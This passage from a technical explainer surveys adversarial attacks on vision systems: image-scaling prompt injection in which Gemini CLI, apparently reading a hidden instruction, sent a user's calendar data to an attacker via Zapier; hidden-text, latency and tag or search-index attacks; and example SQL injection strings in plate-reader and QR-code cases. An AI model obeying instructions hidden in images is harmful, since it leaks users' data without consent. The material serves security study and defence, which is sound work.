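The hidden picture can also contain hostile text, which the program passes to a vision-language model. The model reads the text correctly, but the user never sees it. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in August 2025 in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. Its main target was Gemini CLI, a command-line program for using Google's Gemini models.

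In one attack, a user gave Gemini CLI a picture that looked harmless. The software shrank it, and an instruction appeared in the smaller version. The model followed the instruction and used Zapier, a service that connects applications, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI showed no preview, so the user could not have noticed the instruction.

The theft also depended on Gemini CLI approving every call to Zapier without asking the user. It did so because Trail of Bits had connected Zapier using the default configuration, which marked Zapier as trusted. If Gemini CLI had asked for confirmation, the user could have stopped the transfer, even though the scaling attack had hidden the instruction.

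Trail of Bits also made scaling attacks work on Google's Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI service from another company. Vertex AI Studio's preview showed the full-size picture, while the model received the small one. These demonstrations show that several products were vulnerable, but Trail of Bits doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded. Neither its account nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* quotes a response from Google.

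To identify each system's scaling method, Trail of Bits used test pictures with checkerboards, concentric circles, stripes and slanted edges, which each method blurs or distorts differently. The company also released Anamorpher, a free tool that creates attack pictures for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. For bicubic scaling, it starts with a picture that has large dark areas and brightens the pixels there that most affect the shrunken version. When a system shrinks the picture, the background turns red and the untouched pixels form black letters.

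*Chameleon* (2025) automates the search for such pictures by adjusting each one according to the model's replies. It reports a success rate of 84.5 per cent across several scaling ratios, compared with 32.1 per cent for pictures that are not adjusted this way.

### Text that survives averaging

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) hide text without relying on particular pixels. They use an image generator to produce busy scenes, such as foliage or woven fabric, whose light and dark areas follow the letters of an instruction. The texture obscures the letters at full size, but shrinking the image smooths the texture away and leaves the letters visible.

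They tested 300 such pictures on four commercial vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attack counted as successful if the model did not report the text at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it after the picture was shrunk.

| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The attack is therefore a serious concern only for programs that shrink pictures drastically. Zhao and colleagues tested whether models reported the text, but not whether people could read it at full size.

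When a program based on Gemini 3 Flash browsed web pages containing these pictures, it detected the hidden instruction in 68 per cent of cases but took a harmful action in only 4 per cent (12 of 300). In the comparison condition, the rate of harmful actions was 2.3 per cent (7 of 300).

Area averaging, which had worked so well against the older attacks, reduced the success rate here only from 68 to 67 per cent in a separate test on 100 pictures. This makes sense because the letters are in the coarse shapes that averaging preserves. A detector called ScaleGuard did better by comparing what a model reads in the full-size picture with what it reads in nine smaller versions. It reduced the success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent, and from 42.5 to 15.0 per cent when the attacker had adapted to it. It rejected none of the 110 harmless pictures in the two tests, but it has to run the model ten times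 for each picture.

### Transparency, orientation and colour profiles

A viewer and a model can disagree about a picture even at the same size. Many formats store a transparency value α for each pixel, and a viewer blends the pixel's colour c with the background b:

visible colour = α · c + (1 − α) · b.

Suppose a picture contains black letters on a white background, and the opacity α of every pixel is 0. A person viewing it on a white page sees only white. A program that discards α and keeps the color c passes the black letters to the model.

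A photograph's file may also include an instruction to rotate the picture for display. If the decoder ignores it, the model receives the picture sideways. A colour profile specifies which colours the stored numbers represent, so a program that ignores it may give the model different colours from those on the screen.

The vLLM flaw described above, which involved orientation and transparency, shows that such mismatches occur in software that people use. A decoder bug can also cause one, as with the face that OpenCV failed to display. These examples don't show how often an attacker could use a mismatch to get a chosen label or instruction through.

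### How well the remedies work

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. A limit helps because it caps the scaling ratio. At a ratio of 2, even nearest neighbour reads a quarter of the pixels, so it is hard to hide a second picture. But an attack by Gao and colleagues succeeded at a ratio of 3, so the limit has to be close to the model's input size. A limit that strict would force many services to reject ordinary phone photographs, and Xiao and colleagues considered it impractical for public websites.

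Area scaling is the better choice for a service that has to accept large pictures. It takes little computation compared with running a network, and it removes the few influential pixels that the older attacks depend on. It does not stop text hidden in coarse shapes, and it can blur details that the model needs.

Showing users the exact model input covers more cases, including errors in transparency and orientation, provided that the preview comes from the same pixel array that the program passes to the model. The preview only helps if somebody looks at it, so it cannot protect services that process pictures unattended. It also does not protect against ordinary small perturbations, which a person would not notice in the preview either. Trail of Bits considers it more important to stop text in a picture from triggering a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent.

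## What can a wrong label, index or text do inside a program that trusts it?

Once a program has a wrong result, the harm depends on what the application code does with it. Suppose the car park replaces its camera with one that covers several lanes. The program now has to find each vehicle before it can classify it and read its plate:

```
for box in detect_vehicles(pixels):
    crop = pixels[box.top:box.bottom, box.left:box.right]
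    index = argmax(classify(crop))
    label, action = table[index]
    plate = read_plate(crop)
    paid = query("SELECT paid FROM cars WHERE plate = '" + plate + "'")
    if action == "open" or paid: open_gate()
```

These seven lines use the models' outputs in five ways:

| Output | Use at the gate | What a wrong value can do |
|---|---|---|
| Label, with its action | condition of a branch | open the gate for the wrong vehicle |
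| Class index | position in a table | select the wrong row, or memory outside the table |
| Number of boxes | length of a loop, or of a list | slow the program down, or overflow the list |
| Box coordinates | limits of the crop | pass on the wrong part of the picture, or none of it |
| Plate text | part of a database query | change what the query asks for |

The gate and its bugs are invented, though programmers use recognition results in all these ways.

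A wrong count is most dangerous in a program that reserves a fixed amount of memory. If a C program reserves room for 100 vehicles and the detector returns 300 boxes, the last 200 overwrite whatever is stored next in memory. A detector can easily return that many. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives 300 as the default maximum in Ultralytics, a software package for the widely used YOLO detectors.

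Coordinates cause trouble when a box extends past the edge of the picture. Suppose its left edge is at column −5 and its right edge is at column 180. A C program that copies the box without checking reads the last five pixels of the previous row, or memory in front of the picture if the box touches the top. Python reports no error either, because it counts negative positions from the end. In a picture 1,920 columns wide, −5 means column 1,915, so the crop from column 1,915 to column 180 is empty and the classifier receives nothing.

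### How much choice does the attacker have?

A choice among 1,000 classes carries log₂ 1,000 bits, or slightly less than 10. A memory address on a modern computer takes up 64 bits, so a class index can't contain an address, let alone a series of instructions. The attacker often controls even less. If the table maps the 1,000 classes to only two actions, "open" and "stay shut", the attacker controls a single bit.

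One bit is enough to open the gate. It is not enough to make the program do something that its programmer never wrote, unless the code already contains a bug that one of the valid outputs triggers. Such a bug need not involve memory. One of ImageNet's labels is "jack-o'-lantern", and SQL, the usual language for database queries, marks the beginning and end of a text with apostrophes. If the gate's program writes each label to its log with

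```
query("INSERT INTO log VALUES ('" + label + "')")
```

then the database takes the text to end after "jack-o" and rejects the rest as an error. The program might run for years without problems, because pumpkins rarely drive into car parks. An attacker with an adversarial image could trigger the error at will, but could not choose any text other than the 1,000 labels in the table.

Other outputs can carry more information. The corners of a box in a picture of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels carry up to 40 bits, although an attacker would struggle to control each coordinate exactly. Recognised text carries far more. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) reports that Tesseract, an open-source program for optical character recognition (OCR), has 111 output values for each position in a line. That is about 6.8 bits per character, so 20 characters carry about 136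 bits. More importantly, the characters can form code that another program runs, such as SQL.

### A table with one row too few

The most plausible way for a class index to corrupt memory is a mismatch between the model and the table. Suppose the car park installs a new classifier with 1,001 outputs, the last of which stands for "background", but keeps its table of 1,000 rows. In C, the relevant code might look like this:

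```
struct row { char label[32]; int action; };
struct row table[1000];

int index = argmax(logits, 1001);
if (table[index].action == OPEN) open_gate();
```

Each row takes up 36 bytes, so the table occupies bytes 0 to 35,999. Index 999 leads to the last row, so index 1000 leads to byte 36,000, just past the end of the table. C does not check whether an index is in range, so the program treats the next 36 bytes as a row and interprets four of them as an action. If those four bytes contain the number for `OPEN`, the gate opens. More probably they contain something else, and nothing happens.

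So far the program has only read from the wrong place. It writes to the wrong place if it also counts how often it sees each class:

```
int visits[1000];
visits[index]++;
```

With index 1000, this adds one to whatever number is stored right after the list. If that is the number of free parking spaces, each picture labelled "background" adds a space that does not exist. This is memory corruption, but the attacker chooses neither the address nor the amount.

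The attacker could do more if the program kept a table of functions, one for each class, and called `handler[index]()`. Index 1000 would make the program treat the eight bytes after the table as a function's address. If the program happened to store the text of the last number plate there, the index would only trigger the bug, and the text would supply the address. This case is contrived, and the attacker would still need letters and digits that form a usable address, and a way past address randomisation.

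In Python, `table[1000]` raises an `IndexError` instead, and the program stops unless the programmer has written code to handle the error. One picture could therefore put the gate out of service. If the programmer has set the gate to open after any error, so that nobody gets trapped, the picture opens it.

In Python, the mistake can also go unnoticed. Suppose "background" is output 0 instead of output 1000, which moves every other class up by one. The programmer notices that minivans now have index 657 and looks up `table[index - 1]` to correct for this. The correction works for all 1,000 real classes. For "background", it gives `table[-1]`, which in Python means the last row. The program then performs that row's action without reporting an error. In C, the same line would read the 36 bytes in front of the table.

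Ordinary testing could easily miss these bugs, because a picture of a vehicle would rarely produce "background". A targeted attack can aim for any output, including one that ordinary pictures never produce. Checking the index removes the problem, as it does in a decoder.

The example is constructed. The researchers who have taken over programs with pictures did it through decoders, before the model ran, not through a class index. In practice, a wrong index is usually dangerous because the program selects a valid but wrong row and does what that row specifies.

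### How applications use labels

A wrong label matters only if it makes the application act differently than the correct label would. If a gate treats minivans, pickups and sports cars alike, an attacker gains nothing by making the classifier confuse them. A classifier's overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how often a given application makes the wrong decision.

Developers sometimes draw that line badly even without an attacker. In *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses*, Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb (2025) looked for mistakes in programs that use machine-learning services from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They sampled 377 projects from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and discarded tutorials, demonstrations and projects that did not really use such a service. In the remaining 87 they found 290 mistakes of 20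 kinds, many of which concerned cost or speed rather than correctness.

Two of the 20 kinds concern how a program handles a result. Ben Amor and colleagues call one of them "misinterpreting output". Their example is a diary application that used Google's service for judging the mood of a text. The service returns a score for whether the mood is positive or negative, and a magnitude for how strong it is. The application used only the score, so it could tell users they were having a bad time because of a nearly neutral entry. An image application makes a similar mistake if it acts on a label without checking the score that comes with it.

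The other kind is calling the wrong service. Image classification returns one tag for the whole picture, while object detection returns a tag for each object. If the new gate used classification, an ambulance in one lane could open the gate for a minivan in the next, without anyone computing a perturbation.

Ben Amor and colleagues also surveyed 50 practitioners, 80 per cent of whom agreed that misinterpreting output is a misuse. Of those who agreed, 20 per cent had come across it in most of their projects and 62 per cent in some. The figures for calling the wrong service were 14 and 60 per cent. These are rough estimates, since only 12 per cent of the people invited completed the survey.

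An earlier study by Wan and colleagues covered 360 open-source programs that used services from Google or Amazon. According to Ben Amor and colleagues, it identified eight kinds of misuse, and 69 per cent of the programs contained at least one that affected what the program did or what it cost to run. Both studies count programmers' mistakes, not attacks, but they suggest that many applications act on recognition results without allowing for errors or ambiguity, and an attacker can exploit this.

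### Boxes that delete someone else's post

An ad blocker can turn a box into an action on a web page. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2019), in *AdVersarial*, studied blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. One design works as follows:

1. The blocker takes a screenshot of the page.
2. An object detector, in this case YOLOv3, predicts 10,647 boxes and keeps those with a confidence above 0.5.
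3. For each remaining box, the blocker covers that part of the page, or asks the browser which page element lies at those coordinates and removes it.

Browsers normally prevent one website's code from reading or changing another website's pages. An ad blocker is exempt because it has to work on every site. But its detector receives only a picture, with no information about who supplied each part.

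Tramèr and colleagues show how one user of a social network can make the blocker hide another user's post. In their example, Jerry uploads a slightly altered picture to Facebook, and it appears next to a post by Tom. The picture makes the detector draw a box around Tom's post, so the blocker hides the post from everyone who has the blocker installed, even though Jerry has no permission to delete it. The attack is possible because YOLOv3 uses the whole screenshot to predict each box, so pixels in one place can create a box in another.

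Website publishers can use the same weakness. The group computed a nearly transparent pattern of 20 kilobytes that a publisher can tile across a page, and it made the detector miss every advertisement in 20 screenshots of news websites. A different pattern produced such large boxes that a blocker acting on them would have removed much of the page, and its users might well have switched it off. A third, placed in the page's footer, made the detector report a false advertisement on 19 of the 20 pages. The publisher's code can then identify who uses a blocker by checking whether the footer has disappeared.

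The blocker runs on users' computers, so anyone can download the model and take their time over a white-box attack, while the blocker has to classify each picture almost immediately. The pictures also stay digital throughout, so the objection that attackers cannot control individual pixels does not apply.

But the researchers built the page-wide detector themselves, to resemble Sentinel, a project by the makers of Adblock Plus that was not publicly available. To keep the test fair, one group trained the detectors and another attacked them, without communicating. The researchers also attacked the classifier in Percival, an existing blocker that examines pictures one at a time, and confirmed that their altered pictures worked in its modified browser. Jerry can't affect Tom's post this way with a blocker of that type, because it never puts content from both users in the same picture.

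Tramèr and colleagues also tried to attack another blocker, Ad-Highlighter, with text instead of pixels. Ad-Highlighter looked for links labelled "Sponsored" and clicked on them to see whether they led to Facebook's page about advertising. The researchers posted a link to a web page titled "Sponsored", which should have made the blocker open an address of their choice in other people's browsers. The attack failed only because Facebook happened to send outgoing links through an intermediate page, and Ad-Highlighter couldn't follow the redirection. If it had worked, an attacker could have used the blocker's automatic clicks to generate fake clicks on advertisements or flood a website with requests.

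### Counts that control the length of a loop

An attacker who cannot make a program do something new may still be able to make it do the same thing thousands of times. Most YOLO detectors compute a fixed number of candidate boxes, so the network itself takes the same time for every picture of a given size. The program discards candidates with low confidence and then removes duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression:

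```
while candidates:
    best = candidate with the highest confidence
    keep best, remove it from candidates
    discard every candidate that overlaps best too much
```

An ordinary picture leaves few candidates, most of them clustered around a few objects, so the loop ends quickly. If no two boxes overlap, each round removes only one box, and the program makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n candidates. That is 3,160 comparisons for 80 candidates and about 184 million for 19,200.

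In *Phantom Sponges* (2022), Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues computed universal perturbations that cause this situation. Their loss function raises the confidence of weak candidates until they just pass the filter, shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less, and preserves the boxes around real objects. This produces thousands of tiny "car" detections where a person would see no car.

An unaltered picture from a driving dataset left the detector with about 80 candidates, and removing duplicates took 2.2 milliseconds. A weaker perturbation produced 9,000 candidates and took 13 milliseconds, while the detector still found 77 per cent of the original objects. A stronger one produced 19,200 candidates and took 37.1 milliseconds, but the detector found only 18 per cent of the original objects, which makes the attack easy to notice.

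On video, the stronger perturbation increased the total time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which reduced the rate from about 40 to 16 frames per second. The delay grew far less than the number of comparisons, probably because graphics processors make many comparisons at once. The loop that Shapira and colleagues describe makes the number of comparisons given by the sum above, although they call the worst case factorial. Gu and colleagues likewise describe the amount of computation as roughly quadratic.

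Whether these attacks work depends heavily on the exact detector. A perturbation computed for the small version of YOLOv5 left only 10 candidates in YOLOv3 and 5 in YOLOv4, so it didn't slow them. One computed on all three detectors worked on all three. Gu and colleagues describe an independent re-test in which Monteuuis and colleagues tested four such attacks on 15 YOLO models and found that the attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes. Monteuuis's team also concluded that no attack could produce enough candidates to delay a system by 100 to 500 milliseconds if a graphics processor removes the duplicates. They based this on timing duplicate removal with artificial boxes, not on running each attack on each device. On an ordinary processor, the delay could reach two seconds with YOLOv5 but stayed below half a second with YOLOv8, which passes on at most 8,000 candidates instead of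 25,000.

Newer detectors don't need to remove duplicates, but this may only shift the slowdown to tracking. Many programs that follow objects between frames compare every new box with every object they are already following. False objects stay on that list for a while, so the number of comparisons grows. In one test that Gu and colleagues report, an attack called SlowTrack increased the average number of tracked objects from 20.5 to 1,678, and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds per frame. *TrackFlood* (2026) attacks trackers behind detectors that need no duplicate removal. With a budget of 8/255, a universal perturbation slowed one tracking system by at most 47 per cent, and the system still met its 33-millisecond deadline for every frame. At 32/255, where the change is much easier to see, the delay of a different tracking system grew up to 13.5-fold, and that system missed every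 deadline.

### Labels that choose the expensive branch

The delays become much longer when each box triggers another model, as it does at the gate. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked a traffic-monitoring program with this structure. Its detector sends objects labelled "person" to face recognition and those labelled "car" to a plate reader. By changing the labels and the number of objects detected, the attacker therefore controls which model runs and how often.

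The attacker first works out which branch of the program takes the most computation. In a version with larger models, reading one plate took 332 billion arithmetic operations and recognising one face about 10 billion. The attacker then computes a perturbation that makes the program detect many objects of the class that triggers the slower branch. Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the models and could change each colour value by up to 4 per cent of its range, or about 10/255.

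The delay depends on more than the number of operations. In the simpler version of the program, an unaltered frame took 45 milliseconds to process. Filling it with about 1,080 false people raised the time to 13.7 seconds. Filling it with about 980 false cars required almost three times as many operations but took only 3.9 seconds, because the graphics processor could handle the plate readings more efficiently.

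In the version with larger models, the attack raised the number of plate readings per picture from 6 to 9,315 and cut the program's speed from 0.578 pictures per second to 0.006, or one picture every 167 seconds. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 hardly helped, since the attack produces detections with high confidence. Limiting the queues between the models restored the speed, but only because the program then discarded 96.7 per cent of the detections, which could include real vehicles.

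| What the attack multiplies | Unaltered | Attacked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate boxes, time for a whole frame | 24.7 ms | 62.2 ms | Shapira and colleagues |
| Tracked objects, time for tracking only | 3.3 ms | 140 ms | Gu and colleagues |
| Face recognitions, full knowledge of the detector | 45 ms | 13.7 s | Li and colleagues |
| Recognitions, perturbation from a substitute detector | 45 ms | 0.21 to 0.52 s | Li and colleagues |

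The last row is the more realistic case when the operator keeps the model secret. There are other reasons for caution. The simpler program's models used untrained weights, so its times show what such a structure permits, but not how a finished product would behave. The version with larger models used trained weights but was still a laboratory system. The driver at the gate still cannot control individual pixels.

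A slowdown can also go unnoticed. One of the programs Li and colleagues tested was a smart-home alarm whose last step, a large language model, already took up most of the running time. The attack increased the number of operations 870-fold but only doubled the delay, from 5.7 to 11.7 seconds. A user might put up with a slower reply, but the operator received a much larger computing bill.

### Sponge examples and long answers

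Some attacks increase the work inside the model instead of the work after it. Sponge examples are inputs that activate more of a network's neurons. Certain chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and a sponge example leaves fewer zeros to skip. Gu and colleagues point out that ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip such zeros, so sponge examples have little effect on their energy use. Shapira and colleagues tried this approach on YOLO before they targeted duplicate removal, but it failed because most of the activations were already nonzero.

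A vision-language model is a better target because it writes its answer in a loop. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it produces a special end token. An attacker can perturb a picture so that the end token remains unlikely. Gu and colleagues list an attack of this type called Verbose Images. They explain that the computation required rises in proportion to the length of the answer, up to the limit the operator has set.

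For example, a model that writes 50 tokens per second takes 0.6 seconds to write a 30-token caption. If the picture keeps it writing up to a limit of 1,000 tokens, it takes 20 seconds. On a shared server, other users may also have to wait. Here too, the picture determines how many times the program repeats a step, up to the limit the operator sets.

### Altered text that reaches other software

Text differs from labels and counts because a small change can reverse its meaning. Song and Shmatikov altered pictures of printed words so that Tesseract read the words as their opposites, while people still read the originals. They also changed dates, times, numbers and addresses in documents from a collection of Hillary Clinton's emails.

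Tesseract reads a whole line at once, which makes the attack harder than one on a classifier. The network divides the line into narrow positions and computes scores for the possible characters at each. The program then merges repeated characters and removes blanks, so that "c, a, a, blank, t, t" becomes "cat". Many such sequences, called alignments, lead to the same word, and the probability of the text t is the sum over all of them:

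p(t | x) = Σₐ Πᵢ p(aᵢ | x),

where a is an alignment and aᵢ its character at position i. The attacker chooses a target text t′ and looks for a picture x′ that minimises

c · (−log p(t′ | x′)) + ‖x − x′‖₂².

This has the same form as the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the target is a whole line of text instead of a class. Every character has to be right, and so does the length. The network also processes neighbouring letters together, so a perturbation that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally". Pasting in altered pictures of single letters didn't work.

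Song and Shmatikov searched a dictionary for pairs of opposites that are spelled similarly and belong to the same part of speech. They then had to filter out replacements that didn't make sense in context. For instance, replacing "fired" with "hired" turns "They carelessly fired the barn" into nonsense, which a reader of the output might notice.

They then passed the output to other programs. A program that sorts documents by subject put altered documents into whichever category the attacker had chosen, and one that classifies the sentiment of a text gave wrong answers with high confidence. Neither program was faulty, since each processed the text it received. Altered pictures could also spoil the training of such a program if its developers used OCR to prepare the data.

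The attack assumes full knowledge of Tesseract and of the programs that process its output, which is realistic for open-source software. It is less suited to the physical world, because perturbations strong enough to survive printing are usually so large that Tesseract rejects the picture as too noisy. One altered word did still work after the researchers printed and scanned it. Song and Shmatikov suggest that such an attack could change a number plate, but the driver at the gate could just use an ordinary plate with someone else's number. The attack makes more sense for an invoice that an employee checks by eye while a program reads the amount.

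### A QR code that opened a door

Text in an image can affect a program even when it is read correctly. Securelist's *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal* (2024) describes how the security company Kaspersky examined a ZKTeco access-control terminal that identifies people by face, password, electronic pass or QR code. When the researchers held up a QR code containing a piece of SQL, the terminal accepted them as a valid user.

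The invented gate program has the same flaw, which makes it easy to see how such an attack works. For an ordinary plate, it sends the database this query:

```
SELECT paid FROM cars WHERE plate = 'AB12CDE'
```

If the plate reader returns `' OR '1'='1`, the query becomes

```
SELECT paid FROM cars WHERE plate = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The apostrophe at the beginning ends the plate number early, and the database treats the rest as part of the condition. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every car, so the database returns all of them. If the program checks only the first record and that owner has paid, the gate opens. This is called SQL injection, and it works because the program mixes data and commands in one string. A query that keeps them separate prevents it.

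The terminal accepted at most 20 bytes from a QR code. The text in the gate example has 11 characters, so it would fit, and the limit didn't protect the door. The limit did restrict what an attacker could steal through the scanner. To read other information from the database, an attacker would normally add a second query with the words UNION and SELECT. The opening `' UNION SELECT ` takes up 15 bytes, and the remaining five are not enough to name what to read and where to find it. Securelist notes that the limit rules out complex injections of this kind.

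The researchers also found that a QR code with 1 kilobyte of data or more made the terminal restart. They first suspected an overflow, but then found in the program code that the terminal waited two seconds for data from the camera. When none arrived, it treated this as a malfunction and sent itself the command to reboot. The large QR code triggered this response, which the developers had written for a broken camera. Anyone standing in front of the terminal could have caused the restart without corrupting memory.

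Kaspersky counted 24 vulnerabilities: 7 buffer overflows, 6 SQL injections, 5 flaws that let an attacker run system commands, 4 that allowed writing files and 2 that allowed reading them. A QR code could not exploit all 24, because the overflows, command injections and file flaws that Securelist describes are in services that communicate over the network. One of these services copied data into a 1,028-byte buffer but took the length from the sender's message. This is the same mistake as in the careless decoders, but to exploit it the attacker needs a network connection to the terminal instead of a picture.

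The network service's password was switched off by default and could only be a number from 0 to 999,999, so an attacker could find it by trying them all. All the services ran with the highest privileges, so an attacker who took over one controlled the whole device. The QR code gave an intruder much less power, but it was enough to get through the door regardless of how well the terminal recognised faces.

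## How can a picture corrupt tags, search indexes and hash lists?

Many programs store what a model computes from a picture and use it again later, so a single picture can change what other people find, whereas a wrong label at the car park gate affects one vehicle once. On an online marketplace, for example, the program computes tags for each photograph a seller uploads, so that buyers can search by word. It may also compute an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the embeddings of similar pictures, so that buyers can search by description or with an example picture. A third value, the perceptual hash, is a short code that helps the operator recognise banned pictures.

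Sellers control every pixel of the pictures they upload, and they earn more when more buyers see those pictures. If the program computes a picture's tags, index entries and hashes only on upload, errors in them can remain after the model that produced them is replaced.

### Adding, removing and replacing tags

An ordinary classifier picks one class out of many, but a tagging model usually gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each tag. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) writes f_c(x) for the score of tag c, and y_c = +1 if the tag is present or −1 if it is absent. Suppose the program assigns every tag with a positive score. An attacker who wants to flip the tags in a set Ω and leave the others alone can then minimise

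Σ max(0, y_c · f_c(x + δ)) over the tags in Ω, plus Σ max(0, −y_c · f_c(x + δ)) over all other tags.

For example, a photograph might have the tags "person" and "bottle", with scores of 3 and 2, while "watch" has a score of −4. A seller who wants to replace "bottle" with "watch" puts both of these in Ω. The sum starts at 2 + 4 = 6 and reaches zero when both scores reach zero. A small extra margin pushes them past zero, so both tags flip. The second part of the sum keeps "person" in place. PGD can carry out the search as it does for a classifier.

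*Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) attacked a picture tagged "person" and "bottle" by making changes too small for people to notice. It also found that JPEG compression somewhat weakened such attacks, which matters because many websites recompress uploads. An unlikely combination of tags, such as "car" without "vehicle", can reveal an attack, so the 2022 paper uses known relations between tags to choose tag changes that fit together.

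Some systems return only the k tags with the highest scores. *TkML-AP* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) studied this case, in which an attacker who wants to remove a tag has to raise the scores of k other tags above its own. A seller may also want a picture to get as many tags as possible, so that it turns up in many searches. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) compared nine attacks with this aim and found that iterative attacks could add more tags than single-step attacks.

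### Results against commercial tagging services

Researchers have tested tag removal on services whose models they could not inspect. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tried to remove the top three tags Google Cloud Vision gave each of 50 pictures, by lowering the highest of the three scores. In one example, tags for weapons replaced the original tags on a picture of a camera. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) pursued the same goal on Imagga, a service that recognises more than 3,000 types of object, with a limit of 500 queries per picture.

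A newer attack, described in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), needs far fewer queries and no scores. It starts with a pattern built from the spatial frequencies models are most sensitive to. It then reverses the sign of the change in one group of pixels after another, and keeps a reversal if a smaller perturbation is now enough to change the label. The table compares its results on ImageNet photographs with those of the strongest earlier attack tested in the paper, using a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255.

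| Service | Success, earlier attack | Success, new attack | Average queries, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 100% | 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 100% | 19 |
| Tencent | 33% | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 90% | 20 |

The attack uses about 20 queries per picture, so a limit on requests would hardly hinder the attacker. Watching for nearly identical pictures may not help either. Blacklight, a defence that compares fingerprints of recent queries, detected more than three quarters of these attacks on a research classifier. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to each query, Blacklight detected none, and the attack still succeeded on 41 to 43 per cent of the pictures within 100 queries.

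The figures for the four services may overstate the harm to a search by tag, because the attack aims only to change the first label. The correct tag may still be second on the list, where a search would find it. Unlike the scaling attack described earlier, this attack also doesn't let the attacker choose the new tag. With video, *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos* (2017) inserted a picture at regular intervals, and Google's service returned only tags for that picture, probably because it examined only some of the frames.

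### Search by embedding

A search by embedding needs no tags. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, describe the usual design, which has one network for pictures and one for text. Training brings the embedding of a photograph of a car close to that of the caption "cars" and pushes unrelated pairs apart. The program stores the embeddings of all pictures in a search index. When a buyer types a description, the program computes its embedding q and compares it with each stored embedding g by cosine similarity:

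cos(q, g) = q · g / (‖q‖ ‖g‖).

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The program sorts the pictures from highest cosine to lowest and shows the first few. It requires no minimum similarity, so a picture with a cosine of 0.35 comes first if all the others are lower.

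An attacker can alter either the query or a stored picture.

### A query that returns another picture's results

Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, altered a photograph of a flower so that a search engine treated it as a photograph of a tower. With h for the embedding, scaled to length 1, x_t for the tower and x_c for the flower, they minimised

1 − h(x) · h(x_t) + λ‖x − x_c‖².

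The first term brings the picture's embedding close to the tower's, and the second keeps the picture looking like the flower. They found that λ could even be zero, because the search starts at the flower and usually succeeds long before the picture looks anything like the tower.

On a benchmark of Paris landmarks, scored from 0 to 100 by how high the relevant pictures ranked, the original and altered queries both scored 41.3 with the network AlexNet. The attack depended heavily on knowing the system. With another network, ResNet18, shrinking the pictures to 512 pixels lowered the altered queries' score by 20.7 points. Blurring the picture during the optimisation, so that the attack relied less on fine detail, reduced the drop to 11.9 points. Queries computed on AlexNet and ResNet18 together almost completely failed on a third network, VGG16, where the score fell from 54.0 to 6.6.

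Tolias and colleagues present the method as protection for the person searching, who could check whether a private photograph is online without handing it to the search company. But the method could also harm people who search with a picture they got from somebody else. Suppose a fraudulent seller copies a photograph of a watch from another shop, and a buyer looks for the original with a reverse image search. If the seller has altered the copy with this method, the buyer sees pictures of something else.

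### A picture that matches thousands of queries

In 2019 Tolias and colleagues left attacks on the stored pictures as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues later showed that one altered picture, which they call an adversarial hub, can rank first for most queries, whatever the user is looking for.

This seems impossible at first, because queries for cars, food and houses have different embeddings. But the embeddings of texts all tend to point in broadly the same direction. Suppose N queries have embeddings qᵢ of length 1, and any two of them have a cosine of ρ. Their sum s has a squared length of N + N(N − 1)ρ, because each query contributes 1 and each ordered pair contributes ρ. The cosine between any one of the queries and s is therefore

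(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / √(N + N(N − 1)ρ) = √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N),

which approaches √ρ as N grows. With ρ = 0.5 and N = 100, it is √0.505, or about 0.71. A picture whose embedding points in this direction is closer to each of the 100 queries than any two of the queries are to each other. If the picture that a user really wants has a cosine of 0.3, the hub easily outranks it.

The attacker doesn't need to know the queries in advance. A new query that also has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the first 100 has a cosine of 50/√5,050, or about 0.70, with their sum.

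Measurements on ImageBind, an openly available embedding model, fit this calculation well. Its text embeddings have an average cosine of 0.219 with each other, which predicts an average cosine of √0.219, or 0.47, with their mean direction. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. A small perturbation cannot turn a picture's embedding exactly in that direction, but theirs reached an average cosine of 0.392 with the queries, higher than the average of 0.311 between pictures and their own captions.

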